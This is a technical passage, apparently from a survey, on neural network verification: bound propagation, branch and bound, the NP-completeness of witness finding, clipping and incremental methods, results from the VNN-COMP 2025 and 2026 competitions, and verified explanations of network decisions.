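It is still worth running the network on the input from a relaxed solution. For A, the relaxation gives ReLU(x − 0.9) ≤ 0.1x and therefore

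A(x) ≥ 0.5 − x.

This is lowest at x = 1, where the network's true margin is −0.5, so x = 1 is a real counterexample. A gradient search starting at x = 0.3 would not have moved.

### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every neuron of a large network takes too long, so CROWN and related methods keep one lower line and one upper line for each unstable neuron instead of the full triangle. The upper line is the triangle's upper side. The lower line is y = αt, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

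The verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of its weight, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never above the margin. Its minimum over a perturbation region follows directly from the formula for weighted sums, so no solver is needed.

For C, the first neuron has a positive weight and gets its lower line, αx. The second has a negative weight and gets its upper line, x + 1. This gives

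C(x) ≥ 0.3 + αx − ½(x + 1) = −0.2 + (α − ½)x,

and the minimum for x between −1 and 1 is −0.2 − |α − ½|. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.7, no better than intervals. With α = ½, it is −0.2, the same as the triangle relaxation.

The tool α,β-CROWN uses gradients to choose good values of α, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. DL2 also uses gradients, but it uses them to change the input, so it may miss a counterexample if it gets stuck. If α,β-CROWN gets stuck while optimising α, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

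Other verifiers use the same idea with different shapes. PyRAT and CORA, for instance, enclose a layer's possible values in zonotopes, symmetrical shapes whose sides can slant in any direction and so capture some of the dependencies between neurons' values.

### "Unknown" and "none found"

A verifier that stops after one round of bounds is incomplete, because it returns "unknown" whenever its lower bound is not positive. A falsifier returns "none found" when its search fails. People sometimes treat the two results as equivalent because neither shows whether such an input exists.

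A failed search and an inconclusive bound give different information. Suppose a falsifier tries a million inputs on C and the triangle relaxation gives its bound of −0.2. The falsifier has shown that the minimum margin is at most 0.3, which a single input would have been enough to show. The verifier has shown that the minimum is at least −0.2, so no input in the region can have a margin of −0.3, and this could be enough to prove a weaker property.

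A verifier that returns "unknown" may still have proved that part of the region contains no counterexamples. The bound A(x) ≥ 0.5 − x is positive for every x below 0.5, so it rules out counterexamples in half of the region even though A is not robust.

A tighter bound can produce a proof, but more searching on C cannot, because it only adds more inputs with a margin of 0.3. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a problem with an inconclusive bound as unknown until the verifier refines the bound or finds a counterexample.

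### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole region. If that bound is not positive, the verifier splits the region in two and bounds each part separately. It discards any part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others. If no parts remain, the property holds. If the verifier finds a real counterexample, it reports the counterexample and stops.

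The verifier can settle C by splitting its input range at x = 0. On the left half, both neurons are inactive and output 0, so C is exactly 0.3. On the right half, both are active, so the verifier can replace ReLU(x) with x and ReLU(2x) with 2x. The terms cancel and C is again 0.3. Both bounds are positive, so C has no counterexample.

Without further cuts, the proof on the right half needs linear bounds. With intervals, ReLU(x) and ½·ReLU(2x) would still each lie between 0 and 1, so the lower limit would remain −0.7. On a smaller piece from p to q, intervals give a lower limit of 0.3 − (q − p), which is positive once the piece is narrower than 0.3. The verifier would therefore have to cut the right half into quarters, for five pieces in all instead of two. The difference hardly matters with one input, but cutting each of many inputs into quarters would produce far too many pieces to check.

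A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Splitting inputs works well when a network has only a few, as the collision-avoidance networks do. For images, verifiers usually split an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases, as Reluplex does. For C, the two kinds of split are the same because both neurons change at x = 0.

Splitting neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks. There are finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has fixed the case for each one, a linear program can solve the remaining problem exactly. In the worst case, the verifier must examine all 2ⁿ combinations. Good bounds reduce this work by letting it discard a part early, along with every combination inside it.

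### Finding a witness is NP-complete

The worst case probably reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, not just a weakness of current methods. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

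Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints is NP-complete. The usual proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition uses this translation on actual formulas. Kaulen and colleagues write that it contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can also be used to find mistakes in a verifier. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

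The following construction has these layer sizes. Each clause gets one neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "p or q or not r", this neuron is

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q).

This neuron outputs 1 only when r is true and p and q are both false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

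That would be enough if the inputs were always 0 or 1, but they can take any value in between. With every input at ½, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron outputs 0 and every formula seems satisfiable. The other 2v neurons prevent this. For each variable x, the network computes

½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values over all the variables. The query asks for an input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, and such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

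Katz and colleagues gave the first proof of NP-completeness along these lines, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of it and repaired them. One gap concerns the values between 0 and 1. The printed proof requires

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and a small number ε, which is meant to keep x close to 0 or 1. But at x = ½ the expression is 0, which meets the requirement, so the construction would accept the false solution with every input at ½.

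The other gap in the original proof is that it does not show that witnesses are short. Running the network on a witness is quick only if the witness can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange show that if any witness exists, a short one does too. A witness makes each neuron either active or inactive, and fixing those cases leaves a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has one of moderate length.

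The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The difficulty comes from the combinations of active and inactive neurons, so if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs there are.

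NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, and many networks are easier. B took two lines of arithmetic, and the ten-input version was no harder. NP-completeness also doesn't imply that the time must grow exponentially. The exponential time hypothesis says that for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2 to the power δn. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models had disproved it, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). A disproof would not by itself provide a fast algorithm for 3-SAT or for networks, but it would remove one common reason for thinking that the time must be exponential.

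### Short witnesses and long proofs

NP-completeness also explains why a "satisfiable" answer is so much easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one. A "satisfiable" answer always has a short proof, the witness. For a collision-avoidance network, the witness is five numbers, and checking it takes one run of the network.

An "unsatisfiable" answer may need a proof much longer than the five numbers that prove a "satisfiable" one. Isac and colleagues ran their version of Marabou on 180 queries about these networks, and it answered "unsatisfiable" to 113. The proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof, each with its own contradiction. Recording the proofs added only 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it.

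Isac and colleagues point out that a method that always gave short proofs of "unsatisfiable" would show that NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" has a short, quickly checked proof. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. If they do, some networks have no counterexample and no short proof of that fact in any format.

Whether NP and coNP differ is still an open question. A proof that they do would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, because in P a "no" is as easy to check as a "yes". But P versus NP remains unsolved, as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) explains. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Researchers have regarded this version as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026)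 notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### Clipping away what is already proved

Recent methods try to use more of the information in each bound. Ordinary branch and bound uses a linear lower bound only to check whether a whole part is safe. If the bound can't prove that it is, the verifier splits the part and starts again on each half, even though the bound may already have ruled out counterexamples in much of it.

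Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN, removes the inputs that the bound has already proved safe. The table shows this for the function A, with the linear lower bound in each round and the inputs where that bound is not positive. Those inputs become the region for the next round.

| Region for x | Lower bound on A(x) | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 − 2x | 0.75 to 1 |
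| 0.75 to 1 | 3.5 − 4x | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 7.5 − 8x | 0.9375 to 1 |
| 0.9375 to 1 | 9.5 − 10x | 0.95 to 1 |

In the last round, the neuron is always active, so the bound is exact and every remaining x is a counterexample. The verifier has found all the counterexamples without splitting. With more inputs, it usually has to combine clipping with splitting.

Zhou and colleagues use two kinds of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the range of each input separately, so the region remains a box. Complete clipping applies the linear constraint directly when it computes a neuron's limits. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a split has added the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping can't shrink either range, because each input can still reach 1 if the other is −1. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 therefore keeps its upper limit of 2.5. Complete clipping lowers that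 limit to 0.5.

Both methods also tighten the bounds on neurons in the middle of the network, which verifiers had rarely updated after the first round because it was too slow. In one example with three hidden layers, fully recalculating the bounds took 10 seconds for each part, while updating the stored bounds for the smaller box took 0.3 seconds. For complete clipping, Zhou and colleagues wrote a GPU procedure that was about 880 times faster than calling Gurobi, with similar accuracy.

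How much clipping helps depends on the problem. The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks. "Parts" is the number of subproblems the verifier examined.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after each split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 142.3 million parts, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million parts, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
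| Networks for computer systems | 4.4 million parts, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Zhou and colleagues highlight that complete clipping removed 96% of the parts for the drone controller. It saved only 27% of the time, because each part took longer. On the third benchmark, it halved the number of parts but nearly doubled the time. With complete clipping, the verifier proved only one more property for collision avoidance and no more for the other two benchmarks.

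Clipping made a bigger difference on harder problems. On a larger version of the drone problem, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, and it took about 29 hours. On an image benchmark with 100 classes, adding clipping to the strongest earlier version raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131, out of at most 168 that were provable.

### Reusing what an earlier query ruled out

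Most verifiers start from scratch on each query, even though people often run many similar queries on the same network. For example, to find the largest ε at which an image is robust, they might try 0.1, then 0.05 if that fails, then 0.075 if that succeeds, and so on.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid repeating part of this work. Whenever its version of Marabou proves that a combination of active and inactive neurons cannot lead to a counterexample, it stores that combination as a conflict. In later queries, a SAT solver, a program for solving true-or-false formulas, compares the current combination with the stored conflicts. The verifier skips the combination if the conflicts rule it out, and if they leave only one option for a neuron, it fixes that neuron without a split.

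A conflict is safe to reuse only if the new query is at least as strict as the old one. In the example from Isac and colleagues, the first neuron cannot be inactive, because x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. This conflict still holds if a later query limits x₁ to between 2.5 and 3. It no longer holds if the later query allows both x₁ = 0 and y = 0, because the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 then satisfies the query with the first neuron inactive. In the search for the largest ε, conflicts therefore carry over only from larger regions to smaller ones. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reuse under this rule is sound.

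They tested the method on 1,000 MNIST images, finding the largest safe ε for each to within 0.001. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35× speedup, and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. More than 800 images remained unsolved with or without reuse.

The gain was larger for queries that the verifier had to split by input, because each half is stricter than the whole, so all of the whole's conflicts still apply to it. On 491 such queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and the number solved rose from 489 to 491. The averages exclude 189 easier queries from the same task that needed no input splits and so had no conflicts to reuse.

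## How current tools combine search and proof

Most verifiers now search for a counterexample first and turn to proof only if the search fails. In the July 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues credited the winner, α,β-CROWN, with 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Both steps start from the same network and constraints, but the proof step adds a bound that covers every input the search didn't try.

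### One objective, minimised in two ways

Boetius and colleagues describe both halves with a satisfaction function, a function of the network's outputs that is zero or more exactly where the property holds. For the property "the score is at most 1,500", it can be 1,500 minus the score. For robustness, it can be the margin, provided that a tie counts as correct. Verification then means finding

the minimum of f(network(x)) over all x in the region,

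where f is the satisfaction function. The property holds if and only if this minimum is zero or more.

A program that minimizes an objective is a verifier if it is guaranteed to find the global minimum, and a falsifier if it only moves downhill from a starting point, because it may then stop at a local minimum.

A verifier can sometimes settle a property without finding the exact minimum. One input with a negative value refutes the property, and a lower bound of zero or more proves it. Boetius and colleagues call a verifier "early-exit" if it stops at the first counterexample and "optimal" if it always returns the worst one. On the network A from the earlier sections, an early-exit verifier could stop at x = 0.96, where the margin is −0.1, but an optimal one must return x = 1, where the margin is lowest. When Boetius and colleagues used both kinds to repair collision-avoidance networks and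 an MNIST classifier, repair often took fewer rounds with the optimal verifier but was consistently faster overall with the early-exit verifier.

| | Search | Bounding |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The same for both | The same for both |
| Use of the network | Runs it and usually computes gradients | Needs a valid bound for every type of operation in it |
| Use of the objective | Computes its value at one input | Computes a lower limit for a whole region |
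| Best possible result | A witness | A proof for the region or part of it |

### Could a verifier bound DL2's loss?

A positive lower bound on DL2's loss would prove that a query has no witness. Most of the loss is easy to bound. The comparison loss max(t − t′, 0) is a ReLU, so a verifier can add it to the end of the network as one more neuron. DL2 translates "and" into a sum, which is linear.

Take the contradictory query x ≤ 0.4 and x ≥ 0.6, for x between 0 and 1. Its loss is

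ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(0.6 − x).

Interval bounds show only that each term is at least 0, which doesn't settle the query. But a ReLU's output is never less than its input, so the sum is at least (x − 0.4) + (0.6 − x) = 0.2. This linear bound proves that the query is unsatisfiable.

The product for "or" is harder. The robustness query for the digit 7 multiplies nine gaps between scores. Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, each gap is linear in the inputs, but their product is a polynomial of degree up to nine, which a linear program can't handle. The verifier could instead find a lower limit for each gap and multiply the nine limits, but if they are all positive, they already prove robustness without the product.

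A better option is to replace the product with the smallest of the nine gaps. The smallest gap is zero for exactly the same inputs as the product, and a verifier can compute it with a few extra ReLUs, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The result is the margin, cut off at zero. A disadvantage for the search is that the gradient depends only on the closest rival.

The ξ terms, which penalise ties in strict comparisons, jump from 0 to ξ at a single point. A verifier can safely drop them because they are never negative, so a positive lower bound on the remaining loss still proves that no input satisfies the query. However, dropping them makes some proofs impossible. The earlier query x < 0 and x ≥ 0 is left with the loss |x|, which is zero at x = 0 even though no number satisfies the query. A "not equal" constraint has no loss left, so the verifier would have to split it into "less than" or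 "greater than".

Agate, a new entrant in 2026, comes close to using one objective for both search and proof. It combines the network and the specification into a single model whose output indicates whether the query is satisfied. It then runs an attack and computes interval bounds on that model in parallel, splitting the inputs where necessary. The competition version couldn't read strict inequalities, and a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so it had 955 incorrect results alongside 254 proofs.

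### Attack, bound, split

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, shows the more common arrangement, in which the stages run one after another:

1. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of inputs. If one violates the property, NNV reports it and stops.
2. Otherwise, it computes a set that contains every output the network can produce in the region, using a fast and loose approximation. If the set contains no forbidden output, the property holds.
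3. If the set is too large to settle the question, NNV computes a tighter one.
4. If that also fails, it computes the exact set of outputs where this is feasible.

NNV stops when it finds a witness or a proof, or when time runs out. It adjusts its stages to the benchmark and may start with a tighter method on an easy network.

On A, each random input in the first stage has a one in twenty chance of being a counterexample, so a hundred inputs would almost certainly include one and settle the query. On C, the network from the previous section whose margin is 0.3 everywhere, the first stage can't find a counterexample, but an exact analysis would prove the property. Exact analysis can also find all the counterexamples, which for A are every x from 0.95 to 1.

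For networks too large for these methods, NNV can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that estimates the range of outputs from sample runs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The search comes first because it takes little computation, and if it finds a witness, no further work is needed. Search can also expose mistakes in the bounding code. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, compares its bounds with the results of sample runs. If a run produces a value outside the bounds, the bounds must be wrong. This check can miss errors that affect only untested inputs.

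SuperSimple, the minimal tool described in the background section, runs attacks and computes bounds but never splits. The table compares its 2026 results with those of α,β-CROWN, which does split, to give a rough measure of how much each stage contributes.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples: SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662, 662 | 161, 418 |
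| Malware classification | 29, 29 | 120, 121 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38, 47 | 54, 139 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 33, 33 | 0, 127 |
| SoundnessBench | 0, 45 | 11, 14 |
| Whole main track | 1,007, 1,182 | 544, 1,982 |

SuperSimple's attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but its simple bounds gave only 27% as many proofs. Splitting probably explains much of the difference in proofs, although α,β-CROWN also uses tighter bounds and, unlike SuperSimple, ran on a graphics card. SuperSimple proved none of the photograph cases, partly because the benchmark's creators had removed the images that basic linear bounds could verify. It also found no counterexamples on SoundnessBench, where they are deliberately hard for attacks to find.

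### VNN-LIB and its second version

A VNN-LIB specification describes a counterexample, so search and proof can use the same file. The search looks for an input that satisfies the specification, and the verifier tries to prove that no such input exists.

Version 1.0 of the language had no precise syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The language also couldn't express some properties, so benchmark designers had to change the networks instead. One benchmark compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. Version 1.0 couldn't express that comparison, so the designers added a connection that copies the input into the output. Another benchmark, about power grids, needs sines and cosines, which its designers built into the network.

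Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on vnn-list, a mailing list for the field, on 14 December 2025. It has a formal grammar, types and nonlinear operations, and ready-made parsers exist for several programming languages. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate file in the ONNX format. The meaning of ONNX operations is defined informally and keeps changing, so a precise query could still refer to an imprecisely defined network. Roy and colleagues address this in version 2.0 by listing the minimum that any network format must define for a query to have a meaning, without depending on a particular version of ONNX.

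Tools adopted the new version quickly. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's main track came in both versions, and four of the six in the second track came only in version 2.0. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

### The competitions of 2026 and 2025

The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16.

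| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |

The penalty for incorrect results can outweigh many correct ones. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances correctly but gave 86 incorrect results, so it scored zero on that benchmark.

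Vibecheck, which came second, was written largely by AI. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It had no incorrect results, which is encouraging for a program written this way, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a valid counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. ACT may be right about all 200. But the benchmark's creators had removed images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, so other entrants had little chance of finding one that would disprove ACT's claims. The creators warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Marabou's perfect result on vision transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound, and ACT had ten incorrect results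 on other benchmarks in 2026.

The 2025 competition used the same scoring but was smaller, with seven tools in the final results and 16 benchmarks in the main track. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won that year too, deciding 2,575 instances, 1,082 by counterexample and 1,493 by proof.

### Counterexamples that fail on another computer

In 2025, the organisers discovered that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different hardware may add a neuron's inputs in different orders.

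Such tiny differences matter because many searches stop as soon as an input satisfies the query. DL2's loss, for instance, reaches zero when the constraints only just hold, so its witnesses may lie very close to the boundary. Users who need a more robust witness can make the query slightly stricter, for example by requiring the score for "truck" to exceed every other class's score by at least 0.001.

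Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. They first required each counterexample to violate the property without any error when they ran it on their own computer, and then allowed an error of up to one millionth.

| Tool | Incorrect results: exact, with tolerance | Accepted proofs: exact, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55, 437 | 1,122, 740 |
| CORA | 2, 20 | 926, 908 |
| NNV | 0, 19 | 747, 728 |
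| NeuralSAT | 5, 17 | 1,382, 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0, 2 | 1,074, 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0, 0 | 1,493, 1,493 |

The more lenient rule increased the number of errors because accepting more counterexamples meant that more claims of "no counterexample" counted as wrong. For each tool, the number of incorrect results rose by exactly as much as the number of accepted proofs fell.

Some of those claims may have been right. If the smallest margin in a region is 0.0000005, the network is robust there, but with a tolerance of one millionth, the input with that margin counts as a counterexample. This is less likely to explain the 382 proofs that SobolBox lost, because it answers "unsatisfiable" without a valid bound, and the tools that do compute bounds lost at most 19 proofs each. Most of those 382 answers were therefore probably wrong and went undetected under the exact rule.

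Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network with fixed software. A counterexample whose output violates the property exactly is valid and can prove another tool wrong. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of a borderline counterexample can still depend on numerical details.

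### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, but the number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proofs: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68, 0 | 12, 8 |
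| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123, 70 | 0, 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0, 0 | 36, 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18, 15 | 0, 0 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but none of the drone controller, which has 275. One reason is the size of the input region each property covers. Some VGG-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the drone benchmark covers a substantial part of the controller's possible states. The type of neuron also matters. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use neurons whose output jumps between −1 and 1.

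Verification can take too long even for networks trained to make it easy. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties (about 5%) across six image classifiers trained this way. On one of the six, it timed out on 14%.

Search can handle much larger networks because it only has to run the network and, in most cases, compute gradients, which training requires anyway. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, involved computing gradients for 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 has. Search can also work on networks with many inputs. In the competition's benchmark with the most inputs, about 1.2 million, four tools each found counterexamples for all six instances.

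## Explanations that need a proof

Some common explanations of a network's decision are claims about every input in a region, so they need a proof and can't be established by finding a single input. The explanations discussed so far have mostly required only finding an input. Certifying that a network is robust also requires a proof about a whole region, although one counterexample is enough to show that it is not robust.

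| | One input settles it | Only a proof settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" | "No smaller rise would have been enough", or "Your income alone was enough for this decision" |
| Judging robustness | "A slight change to this picture alters its label" | "No slight change to this picture alters its label" |

### The nearest counterfactual

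*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) treats a trained network as something like a database that people can query in a formal language. The simplest language in the paper is first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol F for the function the network computes. Formulas can add, multiply and compare numbers, and can use the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". They can use F's outputs but cannot refer to neurons or weights, so the language treats the network as a black box.

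Local robustness needs a "for every" in this language, and so does the nearest counterfactual. Suppose a lender approves applications with a score of at least 0.9 and refuses the application x₀. The nearest approved application is an x such that

F(x) ≥ 0.9 and, for every y, if F(y) ≥ 0.9 then d(x, x₀) ≤ d(y, x₀).

(Grohe and colleagues write "> 0.9". With a strict inequality and a continuous network, no x satisfies the formula, because from any approved x one can move slightly closer to x₀ and still be above 0.9.)

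A search can find an x, and one run of the network confirms that its score is high enough. The rest of the formula is about all other applications, so that run can't confirm it. Even a search that rewards smaller changes, like the one used by Wachter and colleagues, may stop at a local minimum when a closer counterfactual exists elsewhere.

A verifier can fill this gap. If x lies at distance r from x₀, the verifier searches for an approved y at a distance of at most r − 0.01 from x₀. An unsatisfiable result proves that r is within 0.01 of the smallest possible distance. A satisfiable result provides a closer counterfactual, and the process repeats from there.

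A small scoring rule shows both halves. Let the score be

2a + b + 0.5c − 1.2,

where a, b and c lie between 0 and 1 and a positive score means "accept". An applicant with (1, 1, 1) scores 2.3. Someone who wants to know how close this applicant came to a refusal might run a search and get (0, 1, 0), which scores −0.2. By largest change, its distance is 1. The point (0.34, 0.34, 0.34) scores −0.01 and is much closer, at 0.66. To prove that almost nothing is closer still, note that if no feature falls by more than r, the score falls by at most 3.5r. It therefore stays positive for every r below 2.3/3.5, which is about 0.657.

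### "SQL can verify neural networks"

Grohe and colleagues also study a white-box language, FO(SUM), the first-order logic with sums mentioned earlier. It treats the network as a table of neurons, connections and weights. A formula can do arithmetic on the weights, sum over neurons and compare the results, much as SQL does with the rows of a database. The language can express conditions on every neuron but not on every input.

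Each language can express things that the other cannot. A white-box query can find which hidden neurons could be deleted without changing the output for a given input by more than ε, which is the direct test of a neuron's contribution described earlier. It can also check whether the network's average output over a range is zero, which the black-box language cannot express. But a white-box query has to compute the network's output layer by layer, so whoever writes it must know the number of layers. Without that number, the white-box language cannot even express the condition F(0) = 0.

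The main theorem connects the two languages. It says that every yes-or-no question in the black-box language has an equivalent in the white-box language, under these conditions:

- The number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed in advance.
- The hidden neurons are ReLUs and the output is a weighted sum.
- The question uses only linear arithmetic, so it may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. This allows distance by largest change or by the sum of the changes, but not ordinary straight-line distance.

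Grohe and colleagues paraphrase the theorem as "SQL can verify neural networks". A query over finitely many neurons can answer the black-box question, which covers infinitely many inputs, because a ReLU network is linear except where it bends, and the weights determine where the bends are. With one input and one hidden layer, a neuron with weight w and bias b can bend the output only at x = −b/w.

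The two margins from the section on failed searches illustrate this. Both A(x) = 0.5 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) and B(x) = 0.5 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.9) bend only at 0.9, so on the interval from 0 to 1 each is lowest at 0, 0.9 or 1. At these points, A is 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and B is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Checking these three points is therefore enough to show that B is robust on the whole interval and A is not.

With more inputs, the bends lie along planes that cut the input space into cells. The proof constructs the cells so that each comparison in the question is either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. Checking each cell is then enough to determine whether some input, or every input, satisfies the condition in the question.

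For a fixed white-box formula, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness of verification, because the theorem needs a different white-box formula for each number of inputs, and the translation from 3-SAT gives the network one input for each variable in the 3-SAT formula.

The number of cells is a serious obstacle. To build them, the method repeatedly intersects every pair of planes and projects the intersections down one dimension. A hundred planes can become 4,950 after one step and about 12 million after two, and a picture with 784 pixels would need hundreds of steps. Grohe and colleagues leave open how useful white-box queries can be in practice, though they suggest that a database could compute the cells once and store them as an index.

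Later work removes the need to know a network's depth. Grohe describes IFP(SUM), an extension that adds recursion and can evaluate networks with any number of layers. For networks of fixed depth, *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* calls good implementations the main remaining challenge.

### Which features were enough?

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features which, when held fixed, keeps the decision unchanged however the other features vary in an allowed range. If S is the set and x₀ is the original input, the claim is that

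for every x in the perturbation region that agrees with x₀ on S, x gets the same class as x₀.

Checking that a set of features is sufficient means checking local robustness with those features fixed, so an ordinary verifier can do it. The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. The empty set is sufficient only if the network is robust over the whole region. The aim is to find a small sufficient set.

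Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, compute such a set by going through the features one at a time:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Free the next feature, along with any that the program has already dropped.
3. Ask the verifier whether the class can now change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, drop the feature from the explanation and leave it free. Otherwise, fix it again and keep it.
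5. Repeat from step 2 until no features remain.

The table applies this to the scoring rule, with the applicant at (1, 1, 1) and free features ranging from 0 to 1. Because all the weights are positive, the score is lowest when every free feature is 0.

| Order | Free features | Lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | c | 1.8 | Drop c |
| | c, b | 0.8 | Drop b |
| | c, b, a | −1.2, at (0, 0, 0) | Keep a |
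| a, b, c | a | 0.3 | Drop a |
| | a, b | −0.7, at (0, 0, 1) | Keep b |
| | a, c | −0.2, at (0, 1, 0) | Keep c |

Freeing c first gives the explanation {a}, and freeing a first gives {b, c}. Both are correct, and removing any feature from either would make it insufficient, yet they share no features. A feature in a sufficient explanation may therefore not be necessary for the decision. A lender who doesn't want to mention a can free it first and report {b, c}, with a proof that it is sufficient. Hinns and colleagues describe the same kind of cherry-picking for counterfactuals. They propose fixing the procedure in advance, which would help here too.

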